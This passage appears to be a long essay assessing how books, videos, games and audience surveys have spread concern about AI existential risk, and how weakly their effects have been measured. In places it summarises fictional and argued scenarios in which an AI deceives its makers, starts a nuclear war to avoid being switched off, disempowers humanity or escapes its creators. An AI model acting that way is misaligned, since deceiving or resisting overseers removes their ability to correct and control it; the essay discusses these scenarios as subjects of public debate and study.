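| It becomes superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligent AI turns hostile | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| A hostile superintelligence defeats humanity | 6.8 | 7.1 |

These readers already found it fairly plausible that a superintelligence would be hostile and would win. They doubted that human-level AI would come this century, or that the step from there to superintelligence would be quick.

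About two-thirds of the rise remained a month later. That is a respectable result for one essay, but 3,627 people took the first survey and only 2,347 took the second, and people who found the subject tiresome may have been the most likely to skip it. A commenter also suspected that readers were being polite to a writer they liked. Readers could tell whether their essay was meant to alarm them, so comparing them with a placebo group would not rule this out. Alexander replied that some placebo readers had written to say they couldn't see what their essay had to do with AI.

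The respondents were also unusually familiar with the debate. Only about 2% had never heard of it, and 60% knew it at least fairly well. Those who knew only a little about it moved by 0.8 points, which Slate Star Codex treats as not much different from 0.5. One commenter found four people in the data who gave the top score to AI arriving this century, turning hostile and winning, but rated their concern at 1 or 2. Perhaps they thought someone would prevent it, or that nothing could be done.

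### The Precipice and free copies

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) compares AI with other existential risks, which texts on AI alone do not do. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. A reader worried about the climate can see that Ord thinks AI is about a hundred times more likely to cause such a catastrophe. Ryan Kidd credits the book with moving him on to AI.

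Ord's numbers make his ranking clear, but they also make his guesses look like measurements. He says they are rough and could be off by a factor of three or so. Thorstad has argued at length that Ord and others exaggerate several of these risks. If Ord's figure for AI were ten times too high, AI would still rank first or close to it among the dangers he lists, but a reader might reasonably go back to prioritising malaria.

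80,000 Hours offers a free book to anyone who joins its newsletter, with its own careers guide among the choices. A partner called Impact Books handles delivery, and the 80,000 Hours terms let people unsubscribe with one click. Impact Books also sends out free copies of Darren McKee's *Uncontrollable*, a beginner's introduction to AI risk. The donor funding those copies says in *Giving away copies of Uncontrollable by Darren McKee* that as many people as possible need to read the book, and asks recipients to pass it on.

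Making a book free can increase its circulation. Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, on global poverty, sold about 45,000 copies in its first ten years, and a free anniversary edition reached roughly the same number in six months. The person who reported those figures still assumed that the older edition had had more readers. Someone who pays for a book has at least some intention of opening it, while someone who downloads a free copy may forget about it.

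Giveaways reach people at useful moments. Marius Hobbhahn and Gabriel Wu both got their books as new students. But people who sign up for a careers newsletter are already thinking about careers, and someone who gives a friend *Uncontrollable* will probably also want to talk about it.

### Putting a date on it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, which is about 165 pages long, online in June 2024. In its central argument, he adds up the growth in computing power, the gains from better algorithms and the improvements that turn a chatbot into something able to work by itself, then extends the trend. He says GPT-2 could do roughly what a small child could and GPT-4 what a bright school-leaver could, so another jump of that size by 2027 might produce a machine able to do AI research. Many copies of it could then make a decade of progress in a year.

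Aschenbrenner spends much of the rest of the essay on keeping the technology from China, and expects the American government to take charge of the work. His readers therefore can't all be counted as converts to AI safety. One might look for a job in alignment, while another might conclude that America should build superintelligence as fast as it can. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund with the same name as the essay.

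Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and three others published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It tells a month-by-month story in which an invented American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to build better ones, while China steals one of the systems and hurries to catch up. By late 2027 there are signs that the newest system is deceiving its makers, and a small committee has to decide whether to slow down. The story has an ending for each choice, and in one of them the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons a few years later.

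Readers can agree with an abstract argument and still put the matter off, as Bengio did with Russell's book. The story's dates make that harder, because a student can work out that she would still be doing her degree when the events take place. The story also offers an answer to people who ask how a computer program could take over, because a month-by-month account has to describe specific steps. Officials can picture themselves in it too, since somebody in government receives the bad news and struggles over how to respond.

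At least one very senior official read it. In May 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's paper and that the subject worried him. Asked about a pause, he said that if America stopped and China didn't, Americans might end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. So he had read it, was concerned, and seemed to doubt the remedy that many of its admirers would favour. (A video version later took the story to people who would never read a long web page.)

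### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them, so training produces a system's behaviour without anyone choosing its goals. Humans evolved a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, then invented sweeteners that supply none. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to depart from its makers' aims in a similar way, with nobody left to correct it. According to the publisher's summary on AbeBooks, they "present one possible extinction scenario" and explain what survival would take, which they think is an international ban.

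The book entered The New York Times's lists at number 7 for combined print and electronic non-fiction and number 8 for hardbacks, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. A version of the same post on another site says that a large part of the LessWrong community had "tried really hard" to make this happen. A place on the list depends on sales in a single week, so a few thousand people who already agree with a book can raise its ranking considerably by all buying it early. One commenter asked what the position meant when the book had so few reviews on Amazon. Another answered that bookshops consider the list when they order stock. The campaign may therefore have helped the book reach people outside the community, even if their purchases contributed little to its ranking.

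The Apple Books listing for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes the publisher's claim that The New Yorker and The Guardian both named it among the best books of the year. In the same listing, Urban, ten years after his own series, says the book "may prove to be the most important book of our time". Scientists and academics also endorsed it before publication. *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes its writer's surprise that so many would put their names to such a blunt title. The endorsements are some evidence of what respectable people are now willing to say in public, but they don't show how many people declined to endorse the book.

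Stephen Marche, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for The New York Times, compared it to a Scientology manual. Other readers were less hostile but still unsure. One wrote, "I'm really just not sure on existential risk", and a commenter asked whether he would at least accept a 5–10% chance that superintelligence built in the next 20 years would kill everyone, arguing that this would be enough to justify a ban. The book can fail to persuade a reader of its thesis and still move him far enough to support a ban.

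People interested in the book also tend to be worried already. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the danger was around 50% before Soares spoke about the book at Harvard in March 2026.

### Paperclips, wizards and calendars

Thought experiments like the paperclip machine make one claim, that intelligence does not guarantee good aims. Most people's first reaction is that anything so clever would realise paperclips are a stupid thing to want. Cantor considers this the main obstacle to persuading anyone, and in his essay he attributed the objection to the reader before answering it. One participant in Alexander's test, who had grown up on science fiction and had never supposed that an alien mind would think like hers, felt patronised and stopped reading there. The more serious objection is that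 the paperclip machine shows only that such a mind could exist, not that training would ever produce one.

Readers don't need a novel's premises to be proven, which is a large part of its appeal. But Harry's methods work because Yudkowsky built a world in which they would, and a teenager might come away with too much faith in what one clever person can do. Habryka answers that real science constrains the plot, which is a fair point about the passages on bias and probability but a weaker one about saving the world.

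Critics who say that a scenario with specific dates, such as *AI 2027*, won't happen as written are almost certainly right. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole story has a chance of about 11%. Yet details tend to make a story feel more likely. In the early 1980s Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, although an invasion followed by a break cannot be more likely than a break alone. Yudkowsky discusses this experiment in the Sequences, so his most careful readers should be among the hardest to persuade with *AI 2027*.

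One defence of AI 2027 is that it never claimed its whole story was likely, and that some of its writers thought later dates more probable even when they published it. Its precision also gives critics something definite to dispute. The danger is that readers who were persuaded by the date in the title may give up the entire argument if 2028 begins and life looks fairly normal, although a later catastrophe would be just as bad.

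### What a giveaway could measure

Sales figures, list positions and ratings leave out the most informative people, those who would not have picked up the book by themselves. A giveaway could reach them if the recipients were chosen at random. The Russian organiser is unusually well placed to try this because he has 5,500 copies left and contact details for many past winners. He could randomly choose half the winners on a list, offer them the novel now and the others a few years later, and compare what the two groups think and do in the meantime. The comparison should include everyone who was offered a copy, whether or not they opened it.

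The effect on careers would be hard to measure this way. Suppose that 0.5% of olympiad winners go into AI safety anyway and the novel doubles that. With 1,500 people in each group, we would expect about 15 to enter the field with the novel and 7 or 8 without it, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 5,500 in each, we would expect 55 and 27 or 28, a gap that chance would be unlikely to produce. If the novel influenced only one reader in 2,000, like the invented book in the first section, all the remaining copies together would add fewer than three people to the field.

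Smaller steps, such as accepting another book, are easier to count. In late 2025 the organiser emailed about 1,700 olympiad winners who had received HPMOR and offered them Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Russian. Within days he had sent out 173 printed and 43 electronic copies, so about 13% had accepted, which is a good response to an email. But no similar offer went to winners who had never been sent HPMOR, so these figures don't show whether the novel made people more willing to read about AI or whether people who ask for one free book tend to ask for another.

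Libraries could take part in a lottery too. So far the Russian copies have gone to libraries that requested them, and a town whose librarian asks for HPMOR may already have had a keen reader. If libraries requested more books than were available, the organiser could choose among them at random and later check whether more people applied for courses from the chosen towns than from the others. Translations offer a rougher comparison. A book appears in different languages in different years, so one could check whether applications from speakers of each language rise soon after the translation. But volunteers usually translate a book because a local community wants it, so applications might have risen anyway.

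None of the giveaways described here seems to have used a lottery. The closest is Alexander's use of birthdays to test essays on people who had already chosen to read his blog.

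## Videos, films and games

In the summer of 2025, 80,000 Hours released *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a 34-minute film that retells *AI 2027*, on a new YouTube channel called AI in Context. The makers expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By early 2026 the film had more than 10 million, according to 80,000 Hours. Nobody knows how many viewers thought or acted differently afterwards.

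### Three channels

Robert Miles began explaining AI risk on YouTube years before ChatGPT, first as a guest on Computerphile, a channel about computer science, and then on his own channel. He usually talks to the camera about a single problem, such as why a machine might resist being switched off. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen wrote about what such videos cost in a 2025 post, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. In a comment on the post, Miles wrote that people had spent about 773,000 hours watching his own channel, and he estimated that they had spent roughly twice as long on his Computerphile videos.

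Rational Animations makes cartoons, many adapted from essays and stories that first circulated among rationalists. One is based on a story by Yudkowsky in which humanity discovers that much slower beings are running our universe as a simulation, works out their science and escapes. Viewers tend to side with the humans, who are in the position of a superintelligence studying its makers from inside their computer.

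AI in Context looks more like television. Its host, Aric Floyd, had acted in films and on television, and is one of the nine people whose stories Bergal collected. The channel's second film, about xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", has over 3 million views. The third works through the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The fourth, which 80,000 Hours' *New video from AI in Context* introduces, is about the OpenAI board firing Sam Altman in 2023 and his return within five days.

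In a review of the first two films, Chana Messinger, who runs the programme, writes that the first succeeded partly because it looked professional and partly because it told a story, which gave people a reason to keep watching. The subject may explain much of its success too, since a BBC World Service video about *AI 2027* was also unusually popular, and another YouTuber made a video about it that did about eight times as well as her average.

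Viewers can also accept claims in a story that they would have questioned in an essay. Matt Reardon criticised the first film for not making an argument, and some viewers called it speculative or alarmist. Messinger's team later felt that it had not been stating its central message directly, so in the third film it set out one whole argument for the danger and said where it was less confident. One commenter worried that this film was too technical for a general audience, and another still could not tell why the AI in it behaved as it did.

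### What viewers did next

By December 2025 people had spent 1.4 million hours on the first film, nearly twice as long as they had spent on Miles's own channel. The average view lasted about ten minutes, or 29% of the film. The film's advice on what to do came at the end, so most viewers probably never reached it. The film also brought the channel about 197,000 subscribers, one for every 45 views, though subscribing takes one click and requires no further commitment.

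Messinger writes that her team has no good data on who is watching or whether the films change anyone's behaviour. YouTube has no test for whether a viewer later applied for a job, for example. The team knows far more about clicks. 80,000 Hours' *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* explains that the team tries dozens of thumbnails (the small pictures that advertise a film) and can usually tell within six hours which one works best.

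Messinger guesses that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour reading the 80,000 Hours website. Including staff time, the first film cost about 11 cents per hour watched, so the equivalent of an hour on the website cost between 33 cents and $33. Messinger says that even the higher figure compares well with other programmes that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile. That may be right, but the range is a hundredfold, so a funder's prior enthusiasm could easily influence which figure they believe.

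80,000 Hours could narrow this gap in the evidence by counting sign-ups. On its page for viewers of the Altman film, it asks whether they work at a leading AI company, have public influence or have useful professional skills, and offers them career advice and a newsletter. The page includes praise from people who took the advice, but no count of viewers who asked for it. A rise in applications after a film would not be enough to show that the film caused it, because applications were already growing fast before the channel existed. Applicants would also have to say which film they had seen, or apply through a link that only that film's viewers could use.

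The best figure for what viewers did comes from a much smaller channel, Siliconversations, whose maker asked them to email their political representatives about AI. Michael Trazzi, who also makes videos about AI, reports in a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's post that viewers sent about 2,000 emails after about 80,000 views, or one email for every 40 views. A Rational Animations film for the same campaign led to far fewer emails, although that channel has a much larger audience. Trazzi thinks this is because the Siliconversations video was entirely about sending the email. Many of its viewers may already have been worried about AI, so the emails are better evidence that asking directly works than that the video changed anyone's mind.

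### The price of a viewer-minute

Abramovitch and Chen wanted to compare AI safety videos in the way GiveWell compares charities, by what each dollar buys. Abramovitch did most of the analysis. His unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

He divided the result by the cost of the videos, counting unpaid work at a market wage and subtracting any revenue from advertisements and sponsors. Where makers did not send their viewing data, he usually assumed that people watched a third of each video.

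The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching, and the other three are judgements about what those minutes were worth:

- Qa is the quality of the audience. A random person from anywhere in the world scores 1, and someone with more influence or talent scores more. Abramovitch suggests that an audience consisting only of the American president might score a billion.
- Qf is the fidelity of the message, meaning how important it is and how well it comes across. The standard is an average minute of Miles's videos, which scores 1. If two minutes of another video are worth one of his, that video scores 0.5.
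- Qm is how closely the message matches what the person doing the sum wants people to hear, from 1 down to −1 for the exact opposite. Someone who most wants viewers to change careers, and cares half as much about a pause in AI development, would give a video calling for a pause 0.5.

For Miles, Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes and a cost of $1 million, or 31.6 minutes per dollar. He gave Miles's audience a score of 12, and the other two factors come to 1, which makes about 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. If Miles's audience had scored 4, as the audience of Rational Animations did, Miles's total would fall to about 126.

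Abramovitch put good AI safety channels at 150 to 300, so this change would move Miles from above that range to below it. Miles disputed the other figures, saying he had received only about $300,000 in grants and that the estimate left out some of the viewing on his own channel and all of the viewing on Computerphile.

| Assumptions for Robert Miles | Viewer-minutes | Cost | Qa | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
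|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's | 31.6 million | $1 million | 12 | 379 |
| Same audience score as Rational Animations | 31.6 million | $1 million | 4 | 126 |
| Miles's figure for his own channel | 46.4 million | $1 million | 12 | 557 |
| Computerphile included, and only grants counted | 143.7 million | $0.3 million | 12 | about 5,700 |

The last row favours Miles too much because it counts his unpaid years, and whatever Computerphile spent, as free. Chen said the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's time. But the range from 126 to 5,700 comes from one well-known channel whose maker was answering questions.

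Trazzi's TikTok clips moved even further in the ranking. With his corrected viewing figures and Abramovitch's preferred cost of $26,000, they received about 160 minutes per dollar before any adjustment. Abramovitch gave them an overall quality of 0.1, which makes 16 adjusted minutes, fewer than the 24 he estimated for a Super Bowl advertisement. Trazzi worked out an overall quality of about 1 for himself, which makes 160 and puts the clips among the good channels. (He had first arrived at 2, but halved it after another commenter doubted that people scrolling through TikTok take much in.)

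The score of 12 for Miles's audience came partly from asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Nearly all named Miles first, and a few said they worked in the field partly because of him. But Abramovitch met about 46 of them at Mox, a San Francisco venue, or at a regular social evening, and he accepts that this biased the sample towards people close to AI safety. Their answers therefore can't be used to estimate how many of Miles's other viewers went on to do anything about AI.

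Several commenters objected to counting minutes, since the first minute someone hears about AI risk may matter more than the hundredth. Michael Dickens ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, and Trazzi's clips came first with 217, compared with 36 for AI in Context and 7 for Miles. Abramovitch replied by asking whether anyone had ever acted because of a video shorter than a minute. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, pointed out that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less per view for short clips than for long videos. That is useful evidence because advertisers have money at stake, but they want viewers to buy things, which is easier to achieve than getting them to change careers.

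Subtracting revenue from cost also distorts the scores. *Cognitive Revolution*, a podcast that sells sponsorship, cost about $750,000 and earned $500,000, which cut its net cost to $250,000 and tripled its score. A podcast that broke even would have an infinite score, however few people it influenced. Abramovitch acknowledges that this "somewhat breaks" his formula, and says that nobody should make large funding changes because of the results. The rankings mostly reflect the values somebody chose, but the estimate is still a useful start because anyone can copy the spreadsheet and enter other values.

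### Who pays for the videos

Grants paid for most of this work. Miles got his funding from the Long-Term Future Fund. 80,000 Hours makes AI in Context, and Coefficient Giving says it is among the biggest grantees of one of its teams. Trazzi asked for $2,000 a week through Manifund.

Rational Animations cost the most, at about $4.4 million. Abramovitch found $2.8 million in grants from Open Philanthropy and $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's foundation, before the channel told him the full amount. Someone relying on those records would have missed more than a quarter of the money. The records are also of little use to someone who comes across a cartoon while watching other videos. Advertising rules in America and Britain generally require presenters to say when a sponsor has paid them to promote something, but it is less clear whether the rules cover a grant towards a channel's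 running costs. AI in Context is open about belonging to 80,000 Hours, but a viewer would have to look further to learn who funds 80,000 Hours.

Abramovitch thinks that funders concerned with the long-term future often spend too freely, and he had publicly criticised Trazzi's funding request before ranking his videos. Trazzi complained that Abramovitch had published in a hurry and understated his TikTok viewing tenfold. Abramovitch denied any bias against him and said that video makers generally wanted whatever analysis would improve their own numbers. Another commenter was "gobsmacked" that Rational Animations had spent over $4 million. Miles, however, thought that he himself should have asked for more money and spent it.

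Chen also has a stake in the answer. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, the version on Manifund's site, he says that AI safety videos are among Manifund's most popular projects and that it might run a fellowship for people who make them. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* then advertised a three-month paid fellowship for 20 newcomers, on the grounds that a dollar buys about 120 viewer-minutes. That figure comes from channels that already had an audience, so the newcomers should expect to do considerably worse. A commenter on the estimate noted that judging the whole approach would mean including attempts that collapsed or never found viewers.

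### Killer robots and documentaries

Films introduced most people to the idea of dangerous AI long before YouTube existed. In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer called Skynet turns on humanity and sends a robot assassin back in time. Some people in the field think such films prepare audiences for the argument that AI poses an existential risk, while others think they make that argument easy to ridicule.

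Stuart Russell's experience supports both views. Science fiction had made the danger less shocking to him, but by his account it also helped put his colleagues off the subject. Perhaps a familiar story makes people readier to take the danger seriously unless they have a reputation to protect and find the association embarrassing. If so, the embarrassment should have faded since 2023, when famous scientists began to warn of similar dangers in public.

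The *Terminator* films are closer to the argument for AI risk than their critics admit. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet's operators panic and try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war to stop them. Bostrom would predict roughly this of a machine that needs to keep running to reach its goal. The hatred, the metal skeletons and the happy ending are misleading. A film needs its heroes to have a chance, but a superintelligence would be too capable to leave them one. In Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* (2024), which has had over 500,000 views, television writers try to make a superintelligence their next villain and struggle to find a believable way for the humans to win.

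President Joe Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain a few months before he signed an order on AI safety in October 2023. Bruce Reed, an aide who watched it with him, told the Associated Press that the film would have given Biden plenty more to worry about if he had not already been concerned. The White House had been working on AI for months by then, so the film probably made an existing concern more vivid. This single anecdote is weak evidence about the effect of fiction in general.

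*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, reached American cinemas in March 2026. Roher, who is about to become a father, talks to people who fear AI, people who welcome it and heads of the companies that build it. The title mixes apocalypse with optimism, so a viewer could accept everything in the film and leave less worried. Ticket sales and good reviews are therefore weak evidence of its effect on concern. To measure that effect, researchers would have to question people before and after they saw the film, along with similar people who had not seen it.

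Animal advocates have made such films for much longer. An employee of Animal Charity Evaluators commented under Messinger's review that many people want more documentaries because of personal experience or intuition, but that there is no clear evidence that documentaries are a cost-effective way to help animals.

### Universal Paperclips

In October 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game based on Bostrom's thought experiment. The player begins by clicking a button to make paperclips one at a time, then sells them, adjusts the price to match demand, and uses the income to buy wire and machines that make clips automatically.

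As production grows, the player earns "trust" from the machine's human owners and exchanges it for processors and memory. These make new projects possible, such as better machines, cleverer marketing and stock trading. The player can also earn trust by curing cancer, bringing about world peace or stopping global warming, and curing male baldness earns more than any of these. By this stage, most players pursue world peace mainly to earn trust, which they need to make more paperclips.

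With 100 points of trust, the player can release a fleet of "HypnoDrones". The trust counter then disappears, because nobody is left whose permission matters, and the whole Earth becomes raw material. Drones gather matter and turn it into wire, factories turn the wire into clips, and a counter shows how much of the planet remains. When it reaches zero, the player sends self-copying probes into space. Some copies drift from the original goal, and the player has to fight them. Once the probes have used up the universe, the player can dismantle them, the factories and finally the computer to make the last few clips.

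Universal Paperclips never requires players to kill anyone. Humanity vanishes during an upgrade, and many players notice only afterwards, because they were watching the number of clips. Players know that paperclips are pointless but keep making them, which answers most people's first objection to Bostrom's example, that an intelligent system would see that its goal was pointless and stop. But Lantz gives players the goal at the start, and they pursue it because they enjoy watching a number rise, so the game is not evidence about what goals training would give an AI.

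According to WIRED, about 450,000 people played the game in its first 11 days. This figure doesn't show whether any of them came to worry about AI, and stories of people who did would be anecdotal evidence.

### Exercises around a table

In tabletop exercises, players represent governments, companies and sometimes AI systems, and an organiser decides what follows from their choices. Researchers connected with Cambridge developed *Intelligence Rising*, in which teams run AI companies and states over several imagined years, choosing which technologies to pursue, what to regulate and whether to cooperate. People from government, industry and universities have played it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 of these games and describes how players raced one another and struggled to cooperate. It relies on the organisers' observations, so it shows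 how people behaved during the games but not whether playing changed their beliefs.

The AI Futures Project's exercise takes an afternoon, and its scenario starts shortly before AI systems can do AI research. One player might be the American president, another the head of the leading company, and another the AI systems, whose real aims the others have to guess. Kokotajlo and his co-authors held about 25 such exercises while writing *AI 2027* to see how people in each position might react, and the results influenced the story. Players have described the experience as sobering, but these accounts are anecdotal too.

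Playing a president in a game may well make the problem feel more real than reading about it. But the organisers write the rules, and if those rules make AI improve quickly and hide its aims, players who leave worried may have learned only what the organisers already believed. A fair test would give a second group an equally absorbing exercise on another subject and question both groups again a month later.

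One interactive workshop does have before-and-after figures, which its maker gives in a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's post. *AI Basics: Thrills or Chills?* combines video with questions for the audience, and has been used at Cornell, Cambridge and the British Cabinet Office. About 10% of participants rate the AI revolution as comparable in importance to the evolution of humans at the start, and about 40% do by the end. This is a large change for one session, but participants give both answers to the people running the workshop, and nobody seems to ask them again later. The question is also about AI's importance rather than its danger, so someone who expects AI to cure every disease could give the same answer as someone who expects it to kill everyone.

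## Persuasion tests with the public

The cheapest way to test whether a message changes minds is to ask people the same questions just before and just after they see it. Average concern about AI has risen in nearly every test of this kind. The rise is hard to interpret because participants who are asked the same question twice may guess that the researchers expect their answer to change, and answer accordingly (a demand effect).

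### News articles and clips

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns for public awareness of such risks, has run two of these tests. In December 2022 its researcher Alexia Georgiadis showed each of 500 American and Dutch adults one of ten news items, so 50 people saw each item. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) lists the items, which included a CNN report about Stephen Hawking's warnings, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie, a 500-word argument from Vox and three pieces from Dutch newspapers.

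Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% beforehand to 20.3% afterwards. They also listed the events they thought could cause extinction, and between 26% and 64% of them, depending on the item, moved AI up their list or added it.

The Observatory also counted everyone whose estimate rose as more aware, and everyone whose estimate fell or stayed the same as unaffected. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the results, objected that this ignores falls and treats a tiny rise like a huge one. People who are unsure may reorder a list from one minute to the next, but the figures for the list likewise include those who moved AI up without subtracting those who moved it down. The 6.8-point rise in the average estimate avoids this problem because falls count against it.

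The CNN report did especially well, and one commenter suggested this was because people see Hawking as a genius rather than a political figure. Another replied that an article mostly about Hawking had done no better than the rest, and that most of the CNN report was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary maker who speaks very well. There were only one or two items of each sort, too few to tell who was right.

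For its second test, in April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory showed each of 350 Americans one of seven items, again with 50 people per item. By then ChatGPT was famous and the open letter calling for a pause had just come out.

| Item | Moved AI up the list or added it | Rise in estimated chance of extinction | Rise in concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on stopping AI "going rogue" | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
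| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time, article by Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Time, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News, video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |

The Observatory suspects that trust in the outlets explains the order. Over 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups. But the items also differed in length, speaker and subject, and the Fox News video was about the White House's response to people's concerns. The gap between 52% and 48% is two people. The Observatory deserves credit for publishing the result, because Otto Barten, who runs it, co-wrote one of the items that did worse.

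Participants also said whether AI laboratories should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* reports that 24% said yes beforehand and 39% afterwards. Support for a government ban if the laboratories didn't stop rose from 22% to 35%. Support for the voluntary pause was highest, at 54%, among people who had seen the CNN and CNBC interviews. Both interviews argued for a pause, so these viewers may have adopted that recommendation without becoming more afraid of extinction than readers of The Economist.

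Peter Wildeford warned against generalising from these samples because the Observatory recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Its users are unusually educated and liberal, and 74% of them had preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The Observatory answered, correctly, that a small sample is enough to detect a large change, but a larger sample would not make participants less eager to please the researchers.

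Neither test included a follow-up survey. Otto mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted. In Scott Alexander's test of essays, about two-thirds of the rise remained after a month.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public lecture at Harvard to hear Nate Soares talk about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better at understanding what people want. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

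Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience anonymously before and after. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. This assumption probably raised the estimates, because anyone who expected governments to step in had to disregard that possibility.

The first survey had 129 respondents from the audience and the second had 113. Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 people who took both. The average estimate among these 89 rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer twice. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

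People who had heard less about the subject moved further:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining person had heard nothing at all.)

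Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to use Kestin's objections. Only two of the ten changed their answers, though, so there may be nothing to explain. Experts also had less to learn from a 13-minute summary, which would account for their not moving up. The pattern among the others is clearer, but Kestin and Soares asked about earlier exposure only in the second survey, and people the talk had just persuaded might well decide that they had not known much before.

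### Why the median jumped

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, about three times as much as the average did. The median rose more because participants chose from seven ranges (such as 40–60% and 60–80%) and Kestin and Soares replaced each range with its midpoint, so the median could not fall between 50% and 70%.

When 89 answers are ranked, the median is the 45th. Suppose 43 people chose 60% or more before the talk and 46 did afterwards (both numbers are invented). The median would then have moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up, a rise of 20 points, because of a net change of three people. If only those three had moved, each up one range, the average would have risen by less than one point.

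The average is the better guide here, although the ranges affect it too. A rise from 59% to 61% counts as 20 points, while a rise from 41% to 59% counts as zero.

### What else could explain the rise

Forty people answered the first survey but not the second. Some may have left early because the talk did not impress them, and others may have left for unrelated reasons. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

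Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the paper, so he had an obvious interest in the result. Kestin had chaired the conversation. They disclose these roles and acknowledge that the audience chose to come and may have felt pressure to agree. The poll was anonymous, but people who had just spent an hour with a man who thinks everyone may die might have felt rude answering that he had not changed their views.

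There was no control group and no later survey. Organisers of a popular lecture could arrange both by allocating tickets by lottery, then sending the same questions a month later to everyone who had applied. Answers from those who missed out would show how much opinion had changed without the talk, and a month is long enough that attendees would no longer be answering out of politeness.

### Warnings as a test of the questionnaire

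In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) at New York University and Boston University tested whether describing AI in human terms (a system that "thinks" or "decides") changes what people believe about it. They gave 815 Americans different texts to read and found that the human-sounding language made little or no difference.

To check whether a single reading session could change anyone's opinion of AI at all, the researchers gave 97 of the participants excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. These readers came to see AI's effect on society more negatively and became less confident that testing could make AI systems safe.

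Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which are measures of how many times better the data fit a change than no change. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and about 37 for safety testing. The evidence mostly favoured no change or was inconclusive on who is to blame when AI causes harm, and it favoured no change in the combined answers about AI replacing human workers.

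The result was inconclusive for loss of human control, the question closest to existential risk, though participants had just read warnings about it. They may have accepted that AI is bad for society without accepting that it could escape control. But 97 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and they answered different questions about control before and after reading. If the later statements were harder to agree with, the surveys could have missed a real rise in worry. The questions about safety testing also changed between the surveys, so the wording may explain part of the drop in confidence.

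Hou and colleagues compared these 97 people's answers only with their own earlier ones. The other 718 participants had read neutral explanations of AI and answered the same two surveys, so they could have served as a control group. Subtracting the change in this group's answers from the change among the 97 would remove any effect of the new wording or of spending half an hour thinking about AI.

### Fear and hope

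In a randomised experiment, participants are assigned at random to see different messages. The groups differ at the start only by chance, so a difference between them afterwards probably comes from the message. Participants can still guess what the researcher wants, but answering questions about AI can't by itself produce a difference, because every group does that.

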